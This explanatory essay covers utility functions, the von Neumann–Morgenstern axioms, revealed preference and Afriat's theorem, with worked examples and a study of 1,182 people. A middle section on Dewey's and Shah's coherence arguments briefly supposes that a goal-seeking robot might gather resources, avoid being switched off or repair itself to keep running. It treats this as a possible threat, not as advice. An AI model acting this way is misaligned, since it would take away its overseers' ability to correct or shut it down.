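# Utility functions as descriptions of behaviour, and how they differ from the values an agent acts on

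## What do utility, reward and values mean?

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent's choices, or its preferences, favour the higher numbers. An agent here is anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. Economists fit utility functions to shoppers, philosophers use them to work out what consistent preferences would look like, and computer scientists write them as targets for machines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, Jeremy Bentham and the other classical utilitarians took utility to be a measure of pleasure or happiness. Decision theorists today mostly treat it as a measure of preference, and the preferences need not be selfish.

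A person might pay a high price for a cup of water in a desert but nothing for the same cup beside a river. The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk discussed a version of this case in the late nineteenth century, in a chapter available from Mises Daily as *The Nature and Origin of Subjective Value*. One man lives beside a spring that could fill a hundred cups a minute. Another is crossing a desert with one cup left, a long day's journey from the nearest oasis. Böhm-Bawerk pointed out that the water is just as cool, tastes just as good and quenches thirst just as well in both places. Yet the traveller guards his cup, while the man by the spring wouldn't mind spilling his.

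The price and the person's choice change between the river and the desert, but the water stays the same. It is harder to say whether the person's values change, because that depends on what the word "values" covers.

### Choices, preferences and policies

A choice is an event in which an agent takes one of the options open to it. A preference is a comparison between options, and it can exist without any occasion to act on it. Someone may prefer Cardiff to Bangkok for a holiday and never get the chance to visit either. Many economists hold a view called revealed preference theory, on which preferences merely represent what an agent chooses or would choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. If preferences are just choices, an agent has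 a preference between any two options because it has to pick something, whereas an agent whose preferences are judgements may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty.

A history is the full sequence of an agent's actions and observations up to a given moment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write it as a₁e₁…aₜeₜ, where each a is an action and each e is what the environment then sends back. A policy is a complete rule for what the agent does after every history it could face. In *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), a policy is a function from histories to probabilities over actions, so it can choose actions at random. The desert traveller's policy covers what he would do at the river, in the desert, after a water-seller had cheated him, and in any number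 of situations he will never meet. An observer sees only the small part of the policy that applies to the history that actually happens.

An outcome is whatever the utility function assigns a number to. It may be a good, a state of the world or a whole history; Wyeth and Hutter assign a utility to each possible history. The person building the model chooses how finely to describe the outcomes, and that choice can affect whether someone has a fixed ranking of them. Someone who likes lemonade better on hot days than on cold ones may have no fixed ranking of lemonade against cocoa, but may have one once the outcomes are "lemonade in hot weather", "lemonade in cold weather" and so on. "A cup of water" could likewise be split into a cup in the desert and a cup by the river.

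### Utilities that rank and utilities that average

Suppose a person ranks three holiday destinations, with Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking. The numbers 100, 2 and 1 represent it equally well, because only the order of the numbers matters in an ordinal utility function. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two options, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. They are transitive if an agent that ranks one option at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, also ranks the first at least as high as the third. Preferences that meet both conditions put the options in order, allowing for ties, so the options can be numbered to match.

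Ordinal utilities aren't enough to rank options whose outcomes are uncertain. An even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now looks better.

To compare gambles one needs numbers whose distances mean something. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

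EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on expected utility describes a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. The table gives two sets of utilities for the three outcomes.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, nothing to carry | 10 | 8 |
| Dry, carrying an umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Wet | 0 | 2 |
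| Expected utility of taking the umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Expected utility of leaving it | 4 | 4.4 |

Both versions rank the outcomes identically but space them differently, so when the forecast chance of a dry walk is 40 per cent, the walker should take the umbrella in version 1 and leave it at home in version 2. In version 1, being dry with an umbrella is halfway between the worst outcome and the best, so the walker would want at least a 50 per cent chance of a dry, free-handed walk before giving the umbrella up. In version 2 it is only a third of the way up, so a one-in-three chance would be enough.

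Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used this connection in reverse to find the distances. We can offer the holidaymaker a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until the lottery seems as good as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that takes a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale, with Amsterdam at 0, Bangkok at 0.75 and Cardiff at 1. The numbers 1, 4 and 5 would do just as well, because the zero point and the size of a unit are conventions, as they are on a thermometer. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, and adding the same constant to each, doesn't change any choice between gambles.

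This also means that two people's utilities share no common unit. Both may have the scale 0, 0.75 and 1, even if one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. Utility is also different from money. Daniel Bernoulli observed in 1738 that a rich man might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, while a pauper would be foolish to make the same bet.

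### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

All of this assumes that people evaluate gambles by their expected utility. In 1944 the mathematician von Neumann and the economist Morgenstern derived this assumption from four conditions, or axioms, on preferences between lotteries. A lottery here is any option that yields given outcomes with given probabilities, and those outcomes may themselves be lotteries.

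Two of the axioms are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries. The third, continuity, requires that if an option lies between a worse one and a better one, some lottery over those two is exactly as good as the middle option. People would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, and so accept a small risk of death. Yet they often reject continuity when the worse option is death, insisting that no odds would make them risk their lives for ten dollars.

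The fourth axiom, independence, requires that a preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed with the same chance of a third. Someone who ranks Cardiff at least as high as Bangkok must rank a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam at least as high as a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam, since the chance of Amsterdam is the same either way. Many people violate this axiom. In a problem of the kind that the economist Maurice Allais introduced in the early 1950s, they prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first pair with a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 removed from each option, so under independence the preference should not flip, and no expected utility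 function over sums of money fits both choices.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function over outcomes such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. That function is unique apart from its zero point and unit.

The theorem derives utilities from the agent's ranking of lotteries. For each outcome, one finds the lottery between the best and worst outcomes that the agent likes exactly as much as that outcome, and the chance of the best outcome in that lottery is the utility. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent arrived at its ranking. Cardiff has a utility of 1 because the holidaymaker ranked it top, not the other way round. People who satisfy the axioms act as if they maximised expected utility, as the Encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory* puts it, and need not have the concept. A program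 that stores utilities and computes the averages would satisfy the axioms too, so the theorem allows for utilities that cause choices but gives no reason to expect them. Several philosophers whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites on expected utility, among them Jean Hampton and Lyle Zynda, add that being representable by a utility function is different from having one. The same preferences also fit a description on which the agent fails to maximise expected utility and has beliefs that break the laws of probability.

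### Reward, and three meanings of "value"

In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn by trial and error, a reward is a number assigned to a single step or state. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with later ones discounted. It is therefore one utility function over histories, and Wyeth and Hutter extend a standard theoretical model of a reward-maximising agent so that it can maximise other utility functions. A value function gives the return an agent can expect from a given state onward, which depends on the environment and the agent's later behaviour as well as on the rewards. The Bellman equation relates the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it.

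That is one meaning of "value", and it comes from dynamic programming, a family of methods that find a good policy by working back from later states to earlier ones. Suppose we model the desert crossing with a reward of 1 for reaching the oasis alive, no other rewards and no discounting. If the traveller with his last cup has a 90% chance of reaching the oasis alive, the value of his present state is 0.9.

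"Value" can also mean the worth of an option, such as what the cup is worth to the man who holds it. Economists have long found the word ambiguous even in this sense. Adam Smith, in a passage on The Victorian Web, separated value in use from value in exchange, noting that nothing is more useful than water, though it buys almost nothing. Böhm-Bawerk thought those two names inadequate and wrote of subjective and objective value in *The Positive Theory of Capital*. By subjective value he meant the importance a good has for somebody's well-being when some satisfaction depends on having it. The cup by the spring is useful but has no subjective value, because no satisfaction depends on having it.

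A person's values, usually plural, are the ends or considerations that actually produce the person's choices. The traveller's might include staying alive, or keeping a promise to somebody waiting at the oasis. Values are not numbers, though one can try to describe them with numbers, and they need not change with the price of water.

Even if we can describe the person who pays for water in the desert and refuses to pay at the river as maximising some utility function, that function may not identify what motivates them. For example, someone who picks holiday destinations in reverse alphabetical order will choose Cardiff over Bangkok and Bangkok over Amsterdam. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit these choices, but they would fit the same choices equally well if the person preferred Cardiff because they loved Welsh castles.

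## Can any behaviour at all be described as maximising a utility function?

Any behaviour can be described as maximising a utility function, as long as the function can assign numbers to whole histories. The traveller who picks destinations in reverse alphabetical order was easy to fit because that rule ranks the destinations. But we can also write a utility function for an agent whose behaviour follows no ranking, by giving a high utility to every history in which the agent follows its policy and a low utility to every other history.

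### A utility function for any policy

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter from a textbook on artificial intelligence, describes a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. The cleaner can detect which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. It sucks up the dirt if there is any and otherwise moves to the other square. These rules form a complete policy because they cover everything the cleaner could observe.

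To build the utility function, we go through every possible history and check each action against the policy. If the cleaner sucked on every dirty square and moved off every clean one, the history gets a utility of 1. If it did anything else, even once, the history gets 0. This construction comes from an early version of Daniel Dewey's *Learning what to value* (2011), a paper on the design of very capable AI systems. If π(h) is the action the agent takes after history h, the function is:

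U(a₁e₁…aₙeₙ) = 1 if aₖ = π(a₁e₁…aₖ₋₁eₖ₋₁) at every step k, and 0 otherwise.

(The cleaner looks before it acts, so its histories begin with an observation, but this doesn't affect the proof.)

No history has a utility above 1, so no policy can have an expected utility above 1. An agent that follows π takes the matching action at every step, whatever the environment sends back, so every history it could produce has a utility of 1. Its expected utility is therefore 1, however likely each history is, so π maximises expected utility. A policy with a 10 per cent chance of departing from π at some point would have an expected utility of 0.9.

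The proof holds for any policy π, whatever the agent believes. A cleaner that moves off every dirty square and sucks at every clean one also maximises a utility function. Following its policy has an expected utility of 1 whether the cleaner believes the dirt is certain to return or can't return.

Dewey's paper argues that agents built to maximise reward share a characteristic pattern of behaviour. It would have been convenient to find such a pattern among utility maximisers too, but any agent can count as a utility maximiser, so a pattern common to all of them would have to be common to all agents.

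### When the agent can end the episode

In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a version that scores each step. The agent gets 1 for each action that matches its policy and 0 for each action that doesn't, and the utility of a history is the total. If every history lasts ten steps, following the policy throughout gives a utility of 10 and each departure lowers it by 1, so the policy is again optimal.

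David Krueger, another AI researcher, pointed out that this can fail if the agent's actions affect how long the history lasts. Suppose that a program can run for up to ten steps, and that its policy is to switch itself off at the first step. If it is somehow still running after that, its policy is to print a full stop at every step. Switching off earns 1, because the history has only one step and that step matches the policy. Staying on earns nothing at the first step, but the program can then print nine full stops, all of which match the policy, and earn 9. So the policy doesn't maximise Shah's function, because a program that maximised it would stay on.

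Dewey's function avoids the problem because one departure disqualifies the whole history. Krueger made the same point about a rule in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which Shah had cited as an earlier source of the idea. Under that rule, the agent gets a reward every few steps if and only if its entire history so far belongs to a chosen set. If the set contains only histories that match the policy, the first departure ends the rewards permanently. Shah replied that the step-by-step version assumed an episode with no end, so no agent could gain steps by departing from its policy.

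Dewey's function also has a weakness. Suppose a fault keeps the program running after the first step. The history now contains a mismatch, so its utility will be 0 whatever the program does next. Printing full stops is still optimal, but only because every other action is equally good. The function therefore singles out what the agent does if it never deviates from its policy, but not what the policy prescribes after a deviation.

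We can fix both problems by making early matches worth more than later ones. A commenter on Shah's argument suggested weights that shrink by a factor of three at each step, for a robot that always takes the same action. The same weights work for any policy. A match is worth 1 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/9 at the third, and so on. At any step, all the later matches together are worth at most half as much as the present one, since 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2. So the agent can never gain by giving up a match now for more matches later, and after a slip it still does best to return to the policy.

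| Utility function | Switch off at once | Stay on, then print nine full stops |
|---|---|---|
| Shah: 1 for each matching step | 1 | 9 |
| Dewey: 1 if every step matches | 1 | 0 |
| Matches worth 1, 1/3, 1/9 and so on | 1 | just under 0.5 |

A proof that such a function exists can still leave most of the practical problems unsolved. Leike and Krueger's paper on training AI systems with rewards learned from human feedback uses the rule to show that, if some set of histories contains only the behaviour the user wants, there is a reward function whose optimal policies stay inside that set. Leike and colleagues then asked three questions that the proof leaves open: whether a learned model could represent that reward function, whether it could learn it from a reasonable amount of data, and whether training on it would produce the right behaviour.

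### Random policies and constant utility

So far the policy has picked a single action after each history. Now suppose a robot turns left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. If L and R are the expected utilities of turning left and right, the robot's expected utility is 0.7L + 0.3R. If L and R differ, the robot would do better to always turn in the direction with the higher expected utility. So the 70:30 policy can only be optimal if L and R are equal, and then a 50:50 policy and always turning left are optimal too.

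For any random policy, some utility function over histories makes it optimal, for example one that assigns 1 to every history whose actions the policy might have produced and 0 to every other history. But no such function makes a random policy the only optimal one. Its expected utility is an average of the expected utilities of the deterministic policies it mixes, so at least one of those does at least as well.

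We can get round this by counting the robot's random numbers as observations. The policy then becomes "turn left if the number is 70 or less, and right otherwise". This policy involves no chance, so it is the only one that maximises Dewey's function. But the change moves the random number generator out of the agent and into its environment.

A constant utility function gives a much shorter proof that all behaviour maximises something. If every history has a utility of 5, every policy has an expected utility of 5, so no policy can do better than any other. This function fits the ordinary vacuum cleaner, the perverse one and one that does nothing. It is also extremely simple, so the claim that all behaviour maximises a utility function would lack content even if we ruled out complicated functions.

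An odd desire may even give all of an agent's options the same expected utility. *A desire that thwarts decision theory* considers someone whose only basic desire is not to maximise expected utility, and who knows this for certain. If one of their options had a lower expected utility than another, taking it would satisfy the desire, which seems to make it the better option after all. The essay concludes that, arguably, all this person's options have the same expected utility in every situation, so they maximise it whatever they do and can never get what they want.

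Dewey's function is at least more selective than a constant one, because it ranks the agent's own behaviour above the alternatives. People were already arguing about whether this makes it a real account of the agent before Shah put forward his version of the argument.

### An argument about whether the function explains anything

Tim Tyler, who had arrived at much the same proof independently, defended Dewey's construction in an online exchange with people who objected to any talk of a human utility function. He replied that humans have one because any computable agent has one. Suppose a computer could work out an agent's outputs from its inputs and internal state. We could then program it to rank the possible outputs by utility, with the one the agent would produce at the top, and to carry out the top-ranked output. The result is a utility maximiser that behaves exactly as the agent would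 in the same environment, and so could replace it.

Tyler's opponent called this the Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function, after the marksman who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes. On this view, the second computer runs a copy of the agent, records what the copy does, labels that action "utility 1", and then performs it. It would behave the same way without the labelling step, so it isn't choosing actions by comparing their utilities. An observer also can't use the function to predict the agent, because the only way to find out which action has a utility of 1 is to run the agent.

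Tyler did not think the hidden copy of the agent was a problem. A machine that assigns utilities to its possible actions and takes the one with the highest utility is a utility maximiser, however it assigns them, and the proof that a utility maximiser can imitate any computable agent needs the labelling step. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks some human behaviour is too strange for any utility function to fit. To deny that people maximise utility, we have to say what kind of utility function we mean, such as one over wealth or states of health.

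Tyler also made the stronger claim that dividing an agent into a utility function and a set of beliefs is useful, just as Pythagoras's theorem is useful despite being a tautology. The division is supposed to show which part of the agent is fixed, which part responds to the environment, and where the agent is trying to steer the future. Dewey's construction doesn't support this, because its utility function already contains everything the agent does in response to its environment. Following the policy has an expected utility of 1 whatever the agent believes, so we could attach any beliefs to the same utility function and get the same behaviour.

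Another participant argued that motives are worth knowing in ordinary life because they narrow down what a person might do. If we know that somebody is trying to reach the airport, we can ignore nearly all of the enormous number of things they could do, and we can guess what they will do if the trains stop running. We can make these predictions because we can describe the goal without first listing the person's actions. We can't do that with Dewey's function.

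### The rock, the thermostat and the twitching robot

If we treat a rock as an agent, its policy is to do nothing, whatever happens. Its utility function gives 1 to every history in which it does nothing. Similarly, *Intelligent Agents* notes that we could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after receiving "2 + 2 =", though this would hardly help us to understand it. The textbook treats the idea of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, so it doesn't need to settle whether the calculator really is one.

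The thermostat is more interesting because we can also describe it in a way that a test could refute. Suppose it turns the heating on when its sensor reads below 19 degrees and off otherwise. We might then claim that its goal is to keep the room at 19 degrees. Holding a lit match under the sensor could refute this claim, because the heating goes off and the room gets cold. The thermostat still gets the maximum score on Dewey's function, because it turned the heating off when the sensor reading was high, as its policy requires, and no other test could refute the claim that it maximises that function.

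Shah's best-known example is a robot that just twitches, perhaps because its motors are connected to a random number generator. Shah was answering the argument that a sufficiently capable AI must have goals because it will look like an expected utility maximiser. The twitching robot also maximises some utility function, but it plainly isn't pursuing anything, so looking like a maximiser isn't enough to show that an AI has goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* retells the argument with a twitching creature and notes that others had made the underlying observation before Shah.

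Knowing that the robot has such a function doesn't help us predict its next twitch. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply that accepts Shah's logic but argues that it misses something, compares the function to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and did it. Both explanations fit any event once it has happened. If the robot broke down, we could then give a utility of 1 to the history in which it broke at exactly that moment.

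The function doesn't give us a shorter description of the robot either. The same comment suggests describing a robot that twitches at every step with a program that prints "twitch" over and over. An alternative program would model the world, work out the consequences of every possible movement, and pick the movement whose consequences match those of twitching. It would be longer and would predict nothing extra.

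We can see the same problem by counting table entries. Suppose an agent lives for ten steps, with two possible actions and two possible observations at each. A full table of its policy needs 349,525 entries, one for each situation in which it might have to act. A full table of Dewey's utility function needs 1,048,576 entries, one for each complete history, and only 1,024 of them are 1s. If the policy follows a simple rule, we can shorten both tables, but the shortest way to write the utility function may then be to state the rule and add an instruction to check the history against it.

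Some of Shah's readers worried that the robot might be dangerous anyway. If it breaks down it can't twitch, so perhaps it would try to gain control of resources to keep itself running. Shah agreed that a very intelligent agent trying to twitch as much as possible could be a threat. But the random number generator isn't trying to do that. It has no way of noticing that the motor might fail, and would send the same signals if the motor did fail.

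A robot that maximises the weighted total of its twitches can be hard to tell apart from one run by random numbers if we see only their ordinary behaviour. If each twitch is worth three times as much as the next, the maximiser would never pass up a twitch to do something else, because all its future twitches together are worth only half as much as the present one. On a normal day, we would just see it twitch. But if somebody cut the wire to its motor and left it able to do other things, it would have no twitch to lose and might try to repair the wire, which the robot run by random numbers would not do. Fitting the same function to both would misdescribe their policies, because a policy includes what the agent does after somebody cuts the wire.

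How we specify the function matters too. In the comment on Shah's argument, somebody has a very detailed description of the world that the robot's twitches will produce, and their only aim is to bring that world about. That person would have good reason to gather computing power and avoid being switched off, because producing such a precise outcome is hard. But the robot produces it without aiming at it. The reasons for self-protection come from having to search for a way to produce the outcome, and a utility function can fit the robot even if the robot doesn't search for anything.

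### Why the outcomes have to be histories

Dewey's function assigns utility based on the agent's actions, so it could not be constructed if utility depended only on the goods the agent ends up with.

Suppose a program takes an apple when the alternative is a banana, a banana when the alternative is a cherry, and a cherry when the alternative is an apple. We can't assign utilities to the three fruits so that the chosen one is always higher, because the apple would need a higher utility than the banana, the banana than the cherry, and the cherry than the apple. A constant function still fits, since it makes all three fruits equally good, but then taking the banana instead of the apple would maximise utility just as well. We can give each choice a higher utility than its alternative only by describing the outcomes in more detail, for instance as "an apple when a banana was on offer".

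Tyler objected, in an exchange about a similar case, that a utility function over a fixed list of goods was too restrictive. It can't represent even a wish for jam after a peanut butter sandwich, just as a fixed ranking of drinks can't represent a taste for lemonade that depends on the weather.

States of the world include more than goods, but they can still leave out the action, which Dewey's function depends on. If a delivery robot always takes a detour, but both routes leave the world in exactly the same final state, a utility function over final states has to give the two routes the same number, so it can't favour the detour. Shah thought that such functions leave out things that matter to us, and saw no reason to assume in advance that an AI system would have one. People often care how a state came about. Someone might care a great deal whether they earned or stole the money in their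 drawer, even if the drawer now looks the same.

What we count as an outcome also affects how useful the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is. If someone satisfies the axioms, ten numbers, one for each of ten holiday destinations, are enough to describe their choices between all 45 pairs and between any lotteries over the destinations. Shah pointed out that in a world without chance, most of the axioms no longer apply, and only the requirement of a consistent ranking remains. When the outcomes are whole histories, the agent's behaviour can't violate even that requirement, because the agent never faces the same pair of histories twice.

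## When do observed choices rule a utility function out?

Observed choices can rule out a utility function if we fix the list of outcomes in advance. For example, suppose a program takes an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and a cherry over an apple. No utility function over the three fruits alone can favour all three choices.

No single choice can rule out every utility function. If a program chooses fruit A over fruit B, any function that gives A a higher number than B fits. If it then chooses B over C, we can still assign 3 to A, 2 to B and 1 to C. But if it also chooses C over A, no function fits, because C would need a higher number than A, and A's number can't change with the alternative. To test whether any utility function fits an agent's choices, we therefore have to watch it choose from several menus that share some of their options.

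We also have to rule out ties, since a constant utility function fits the whole cycle. We could check whether the program pays a penny each time for the fruit it takes, in which case going round the cycle would also lose it money. Economists use prices to rule out ties when they study shoppers.

### Shopping baskets and the weak axiom

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through their purchases, without first assuming a utility function. If we know the prices, we know what else a shopper could have bought for the same money.

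Suppose apples cost £1 and bananas cost £2, and a shopper spends £5 on one apple and two bananas. Two apples and one banana would have cost £4, leaving £1 for more fruit. If the shopper always prefers more fruit to less, the basket they bought must be strictly better than the one they passed up. The next week the prices are swapped, and the shopper spends £5 on two apples and one banana.

| | One apple, two bananas | Two apples, one banana |
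|---|---|---|
| Week 1: apples £1, bananas £2 | £5 (bought) | £4 |
| Week 2: apples £2, bananas £1 | £4 | £5 (bought) |

In each of the two weeks, the shopper buys one basket even though the basket they buy in the other week would cost less. A utility function that always ranks more fruit higher would have to rank each basket strictly above the other, so no such function fits both purchases.

A shopper breaks the weak axiom of revealed preference if they buy basket x when they could have afforded a different basket y, and on another occasion buy y when they could have afforded x. With three or more goods, a shopper can obey the weak axiom and still choose in a cycle, buying x when y was affordable, y when z was affordable, and z when x was affordable.

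The generalised axiom of revealed preference covers these longer cycles. A basket x is revealed preferred to y if a chain of purchases leads from x to y, where each later basket was affordable when the shopper bought the one before it. The axiom then requires that x cost at least as much as y at the prices at which the shopper bought y. The two may cost the same, because the shopper may like them equally.

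### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who maximises a utility function that always favours more goods will obey the generalised axiom. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the converse. If a finite list of purchases passes the test, there is a utility function that the shopper maximised every time, given the prices and what they spent. (Afriat stated the condition slightly differently, and Hal Varian later put it in the form of the generalised axiom.)

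The proof looks for two numbers for each purchase. One is uᵢ, the utility of the basket xᵢ. The other is λᵢ, which must be positive and acts as the utility of an extra pound when the shopper bought that basket. If pⱼ stands for the prices at purchase j, the numbers must satisfy

uᵢ − uⱼ ≤ λⱼ × pⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ) for every pair of purchases i and j.

The term pⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ) is how much more basket i would have cost than basket j at the time of purchase j. Basket i can be better than basket j by at most what that extra money was worth.

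For our shopper, the basket they passed up was £1 cheaper each time. The inequalities become u₁ − u₂ ≤ −λ₂ and u₂ − u₁ ≤ −λ₁. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

Now suppose that the shopper buys more of whichever fruit is cheap: two apples and one banana in week 1, and one apple and two bananas in week 2. Each basket costs £4, and the other would have cost £5. The inequalities are now u₁ − u₂ ≤ λ₂ and u₂ − u₁ ≤ λ₁, and we can satisfy them by making the two utilities equal and setting both λs to 1. These numbers give us a utility function:

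U = the smaller of (apples + 2 × bananas) and (2 × apples + bananas).

Both baskets have a utility of 4. In week 1, apples + 2 × bananas is the price of the basket in pounds, so nothing the shopper could buy for £4 has a utility above 4. The other expression gives the price in week 2, so the same argument applies.

Other functions fit these purchases too. For example, the number of apples multiplied by the number of bananas also makes both baskets the best that £4 could buy. But the two functions rank some baskets differently when we haven't seen the shopper choose between them. Six apples and no bananas have a utility of 6 on the function above and 0 when we multiply, so only the function above ranks them higher than two apples and one banana. If purchases pass Afriat's test, at least one utility function fits them, and usually many do.

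Purchases at fixed prices also cannot refute some features of a utility function. For example, economists often assume that utility is concave, meaning roughly that each extra helping adds less than the one before. Afriat's theorem implies that if a finite list of purchases fits some utility function that always favours more goods, it also fits a concave one.

### How far from consistent?

The generalised axiom gives a yes-or-no answer, so a shopper who wastes a penny fails it just as surely as one who wastes half their income. In 1972 Afriat suggested a measure of how serious the violations are, which economists now call the critical cost efficiency index. We pick a fraction e, and count x as preferred to y only if y would have been affordable with that fraction of what the shopper spent on x:

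e × (p·x) ≥ p·y, where p are the prices at which the shopper bought x.

The index is the largest e at which the remaining comparisons obey the generalised axiom. Our inconsistent shopper spent £5 each week when the other basket cost £4. With e at 0.9, the reduced budget is £4.50, which still covers the other basket with 50p to spare, so the contradiction remains. With e at 0.8, the reduced budget is £4, which only just covers the other basket. The two baskets could then be equally good, so the contradiction disappears and the index is 0.8.

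If the basket the shopper passed up had cost £4.95 each week, the index would have been 0.99. But one large violation can lower the index more than many small ones. Houtman and Maks instead find the largest set of choices that are consistent with each other. For our shopper, that set contains one of the two purchases.

### When a pass means little

Some tests are so easy that almost anyone would pass. Suppose we had raised the shopper's budget in week 2 and left the prices alone. If the shopper spends the whole budget each week, no purchases could break the axiom, because the week 2 basket would have cost more than the week 1 budget.

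In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed checking how often somebody who chose at random would fail. For the two weeks in the table, suppose that the fruit can be cut up and that a random shopper spends £5 each week, with every point along the budget line equally likely. They break the axiom when each week's basket would have cost less than £5 in the other week. This is true of the baskets on one third of each budget line, so the chance of a violation is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9. The random shopper would pass 89 per cent of the time, so a pass is only weak evidence that a real shopper is maximising a utility function.

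Random choices between pairs of options often fit a ranking by chance. With three fruits, six of the eight possible ways to choose from the three pairs fit a ranking, and the other two are cycles.

| Options | Pairs | Chance that random choices fit a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 12% |
| 10 | 45 | about 1 in 10 million |

If someone's choices between all 45 pairs of ten holiday destinations fit a ranking, the fit is probably not due to chance. But they may not have thought about the holidays, since choosing by reverse alphabetical order would also fit a ranking.

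### An experiment with 1,182 people

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) ran a test of this kind in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, with adults from a survey panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a person divided points between a blue account and a red one by choosing a position on a line on a graph. One line in the instructions offered 20 blue points and 41 red ones, or 55.4 blue and 17.6 red. The computer then picked one account, with equal chances, and only the points in that account counted. The slope of the line, which changed at random from round to round, set how many points in one account a person gave up for each extra point in the other, as a pair of prices would. At the end, each person received €0.25 a point for one randomly chosen round.

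The test was hard to pass by luck. Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 people who chose at random, and every one broke the generalised axiom at least once. The simulated people's efficiency index averaged 0.659, against 0.881 for the real participants. More than half of the real participants scored above 0.925, compared with about 5 per cent of the simulated people.

Only 269 participants (22.8 per cent) had no violations. Taken strictly, this means that no fixed utility function that always favours more points fits the choices of the other 77.2 per cent. But about 45 per cent of all participants scored above 0.95, a threshold Varian had suggested for counting someone as close enough to a utility maximiser. On average, about 22 of a person's 25 choices were consistent with each other.

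We can't tell from a violation alone what caused it. Choi and colleagues mention slips with the mouse, arithmetic mistakes and simple rules of thumb as possible causes. They also consider that a person's preferences may depend on something the experiment didn't measure. The person can still pass the test if that factor stays the same, but if it changes between rounds, they may fail even though they maximise a utility function every time, because their utility function over points changes too.

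The scores don't seem to be mere noise, because a one standard deviation increase in the index was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics. The association stayed about the same size when Choi and colleagues added further controls, such as past income, although controls can't rule out every other explanation.

Consistency is also a low standard. Someone who puts every point in the blue account in every round gets a perfect score, because they maximise the number of blue points. But the accounts were equally likely to pay out, so whenever the line allowed more red points than blue, putting everything in red would have given the same chance of a bigger prize. Twenty-nine people almost always put everything in the same account.

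Choi and colleagues tested for this by adding a mirror image of each person's choices, with the colours swapped, and checking the combined set for consistency. Someone who cares only about the size and chance of the prizes should be consistent across both halves. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. The hypothesis was now narrower and easier to refute because colour could not count as part of the outcome.

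### The Allais choices

Expected utility theory is narrower still. As Choi and colleagues point out, a person can obey the generalised axiom and break the axioms of expected utility. The Allais choices show how. We can set them out as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Risky option | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
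| 34 winning tickets | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |
| 33 winning tickets | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |

Many people prefer the safe option to the risky one, but prefer 33 winning tickets to 34. Let the utility of $0 be 0. If they maximise expected utility, the preference for safety means that

U($2,400) > 0.33 × U($2,500) + 0.66 × U($2,400), and so 0.34 × U($2,400) > 0.33 × U($2,500).

The preference for 33 winning tickets means that 0.33 × U($2,500) > 0.34 × U($2,400), which is the exact opposite.

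But the preferences contain no cycle. If we treat each of the four options as an outcome in its own right, a utility function that gives the safe option 4, the risky option 3, the 33 tickets 2 and the 34 tickets 1 fits both choices. The Allais choices show that these people don't average the utilities of sums of money, but these people may still have a ranking of options.

Some theories fall in between. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, defends one on which people can rationally give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. To value a gamble, we start with the utility of the worst outcome and add each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. If the weight always equals the chance, the result is ordinary expected utility.

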